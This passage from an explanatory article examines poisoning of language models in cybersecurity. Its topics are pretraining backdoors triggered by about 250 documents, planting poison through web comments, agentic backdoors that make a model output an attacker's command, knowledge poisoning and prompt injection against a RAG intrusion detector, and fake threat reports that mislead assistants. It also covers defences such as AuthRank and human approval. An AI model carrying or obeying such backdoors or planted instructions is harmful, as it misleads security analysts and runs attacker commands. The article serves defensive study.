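Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability of each token $w_t$ given the ones before it. Choosing each token at random from 50 equally likely options gives a perplexity of 50. The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but no attack succeeded with 100.

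The models learned from about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and a poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average. For $N$ poisoned documents and $P$ parameters, the poisoning rate is therefore

$$\frac{1680\,N}{20\,P}$$

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in every model, after a similar number of poisoned documents, even though the largest model had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This indicates that the poisoned share of the text did not decide the outcome.

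Other experiments gave the same result. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. When they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

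The paper's title describes the number as only roughly constant. The researchers trained models of four sizes with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, so the number needed could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest without their noticing. Even that increase would be small compared with the growth in clean text.

Gibberish from a security assistant would be a nuisance, but analysts would notice it. In this experiment, Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor could trigger harmful actions or survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

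The result also concerns backdoors, not availability attacks, which degrade a model's general performance. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this general damage, measured as the rise in perplexity on clean text, and relates it to the share of poisoned data. It also finds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training.

### From web comments to training data

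The attacker still has to get the documents into someone's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through comments on web pages. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, not on the live sites, then applied the text extraction and filters of an open training pipeline.

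Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Most of these attempts would fail because the page had no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 pages, provided the sites accepted the posts and the archive collected them.

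The comparison with 250 documents is loose, though, because the inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, making them much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents. Some developers use a language model to rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of false claims.

False claims are the greater concern for an assistant that people consult for facts. To test their effect, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the models chose the favoured company 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference fell to seven points for the smallest model and less than three for the largest. Later training can apparently remove much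 of a mild bias, especially from larger models.

### Backdoors that produce commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found the opposite pattern for a more harmful behaviour, running an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning rose with model size, from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion.

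These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that produced the command in 8% of independent attempts would score 93%, since $1 - 0.92^{32} \approx 0.93$. This measure is appropriate when an attacker gets many chances, but it overstates the risk in a single use.

The high rates also came from an ordinary-looking trigger, a type of file path that the user's own request might contain. A rare string of symbols worked on only about 10% of prompts with the largest model. The attacker has to plant this string in text the agent will read, and the test prompts placed it in material such as chat messages and log excerpts, which security assistants routinely read.

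Souly and colleagues left open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned documents, and the agent experiment suggests that they do. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish attack, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Some of the difference may be due to the clean training that followed. The models were smaller than Souly and colleagues' largest, and all were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for harmful commands.

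Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose worked much better than fake conversations. With the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 93% of the time using prose documents and 3% using fake conversations. Filtering out fake conversations would therefore miss the stronger attack.

### An intrusion detector that looks up past traffic

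Retrieval poisoning needs no training run. In August 2026, *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* tested it on RAG-IDS, a detector that describes each network flow in text and retrieves the five most similar flows from a store of 2,000 labeled ones. A language model with 7 billion parameters then chooses one of ten labels, such as "benign" or "exploits". This was a laboratory test using public data, not a test of a cloud security service.

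The attacker can query the detector and add records to the store, for example through an outside threat feed. The attacker adds copies of real attacks relabeled "benign". When a similar attack occurs, the detector retrieves these copies, so the model's input includes near-identical traffic marked harmless.

The table shows the average macro-F1, which gives all ten classes equal weight, over three runs of 499 flows each.

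| False records added | Without defences | With all defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% (20 records) | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% (100) | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% (200) | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% (400) | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% (600) | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The detector was weak even before the attack. Boosted decision trees scored 0.678 on the same flows. The researchers therefore suggest using RAG-IDS alongside conventional detectors, mainly to explain alerts.

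The defences did not help from 5% poison upward. With 30% poison, the defended detector kept 57% of the original score, compared with 62% for the undefended detector. The paper describes the defences as recovering performance on the basis of the 57% figure.

All three defences move suspicious records down the ranking instead of deleting them. One penalises records that are not similar enough to the flow in question, but it made no difference because copies of real attacks closely resemble new ones. Another looks for phrases typical of planted instructions, which these false records do not contain.

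The third compares each record with the average record of every class. If $\delta_\ell$ is the distance to the average for the record's own label and $\delta_{\min}$ the distance to the nearest class, a mismatch brings a penalty of about

$$\frac{\delta_\ell - \delta_{\min}}{\delta_\ell}$$

The check gives a penalty of 0.75 to a record labeled benign that is at a distance of 0.8 from the benign average and 0.2 from an attack class. In one run with 30% poison, the check on its own lowered the score from 0.170 to 0.153, although it should work well against this attack because the false records still look like attacks. The researchers attribute the drop to the check pushing useful records out of the top five. In a separate test, the top five included a record of the correct class for only 19% of flows, so the classes probably overlap too much for the check to work. The check also relies on averages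 calculated before the attacker changed the store.

The defences took about five milliseconds of the nearly two seconds spent on each flow. A stricter filter, which removed records below a similarity limit, did more damage than the attack. With 1% poison in one run, it cut the score from 0.262 to 0.188.

Adding only one or two false records did not change the score in the single run that tested this. This suggests that so few records do little general damage, but the score is an average over 499 varied flows, which makes it a poor test of an attack aimed at one of them.

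The researchers also tried prompt injection, in which a retrieved document contains instructions for the model. When the model received one such document among five, 0.6% to 2.4% of labels flipped to the attacker's choice, compared with 35% to 55% when it received that document alone. Legitimate documents can apparently counteract a planted one if the store contains some on the same subject.

### Fabricated threat reports

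A new threat often has no other documents about it, and a convincing fake report may fool people as well as software. In 2021, researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports. They gave it the first sentences of real texts and had it invent the rest. Ten security professionals, with 15 years of experience on average, each judged 56 texts, half of them fake. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes (79%) and 206 of the 280 genuine texts (74%) as genuine, so they could not tell the two apart. However, they worked without the search engines that analysts would normally use.

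The researchers also gave a fake text about the SolarWinds hack, a large espionage campaign, to software that builds a knowledge graph. The software stored the invented details alongside true ones, and a search for campaigns that used an invented technique then returned SolarWinds. This is a single example, so it does not show how often the software would accept fake text.

*AuthRank* (2025) cites later research by Huang and colleagues, who also found that people, whatever their background, could not recognise machine-written threat reports. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, who wrote *AuthRank*, then tested an attack that prepares for a future malware campaign. The attacker publishes a blog post under an invented expert's name, stating that a domain they will later use for malware is harmless and advising readers to suppress alerts about it.

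Jia and colleagues' assistant searched about 300 excerpts from threat reports and news, found the post and described the domain as benign. One document was enough because nobody else had written about the domain. The post also noted that no VirusTotal scanner had flagged the domain, but one would expect that of a malicious domain before its first use.

### One report in many organisations

Organisations exchange threat reports and lists of suspicious addresses through feeds, often automatically, so that each can learn from attacks on the others. Suppose a feed collects the blog post and passes it to 200 subscribers. Each subscriber's software copies it into a local document store, and 200 assistants can now give the same wrong answer. If some subscribers publish summaries, other feeds may collect those too. An analyst who checks the claim then finds several reports that agree, although all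 of them are based on one post. The wrong malware name for Panda's harmless test program probably spread between antivirus vendors in a similar way.

Copies of a false report remain after the original post is deleted. The report can also become data poisoning in the strict sense if a vendor uses a feed containing it to label training data. False reports may instead describe a legitimate service as malicious, leading subscribers to block it.

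Jia and colleagues warn that sharing amplifies false reports, but they tested only one document store, and the Maryland researchers kept their fakes on their own machines. Spread through feeds is therefore plausible given how feeds work, but it has not been measured. The nearest real incident is a campaign that Google discovered in January 2021, in which government-backed attackers used fake accounts and blog posts to target security researchers. It shows that attackers create false security sources, but not that automated systems ingested what they wrote.

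### Ranking sources, checking agreement and asking a person

Since wording is a poor guide to whether a report is genuine, AuthRank looks at how much support a document has from others. It adapts PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. A language model judges whether a newer document continues the discussion in an older one, and AuthRank treats each such link as a citation. The basic score of document $i$ is

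$$\alpha_i = \frac{1-\beta}{n} + \beta \sum_{j \to i} \frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\,\alpha_j$$

where $n$ is the number of documents, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the link from $j$ to $i$, and $\beta$ is 0.85. A document that nobody cites gets only the first term, which is 0.0005 in a store of 300. This keeps the attacker's post near the bottom, and with AuthRank the assistant answered that it did not know whether the domain was malicious.

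The first genuine report of a new attack has no citations either. AuthRank gives extra credit to authors whose earlier documents scored well, but an unknown researcher with an important discovery would rank as low as the attacker. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure how often it occurs.

They also asked five questions about known groups of attackers, with ten planted passages for each question. The assistant answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only planted passages. They give no results for the same questions without AuthRank, so the benefit is hard to judge. On a larger set of general questions, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases.

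The attacker in these tests did not know about the ranking. An attacker who did could publish several posts that support each other. Searching a knowledge graph instead of the original text gives only partial protection. *GraphRAG under Fire* found that the usual planted passages work less well against such systems, but Jia and colleagues cite it as showing that attackers can insert false links that make a planted document look well supported.

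Agreement between documents is useful only if they come from independent sources. For some of Jia and colleagues' questions, the assistant retrieved just one genuine article among the planted passages, so a majority vote would have favoured the attacker. A better check is to trace each report to whoever first observed the activity and count those observers. An organisation's own logs are particularly valuable, because a false blog post cannot change them. A very new threat may have only one source, in which case the assistant should present the claim as unconfirmed.

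Human approval limits the damage when these checks fail. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends confirmation for high-risk commands. This works whatever the trigger is, because a person can often see that a command has nothing to do with the task. The response component of RAG-IDS blocks some kinds of traffic automatically and lets staff override it. An override offers less protection than approval beforehand because it comes after the action. The researchers did not evaluate this component.

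A false report is harder to spot, as the 2021 experiment with professionals showed. A reviewer who sees only the assistant's summary has only the attacker's evidence to judge, so the approval screen should also show the original source, its date and any matching activity in the organisation's logs. The approval rule must also cover decisions to ignore something. The instruction in the fake blog post was to suppress an alert, not to block a server or run a command, so a rule limited to high-risk commands might not cover it.
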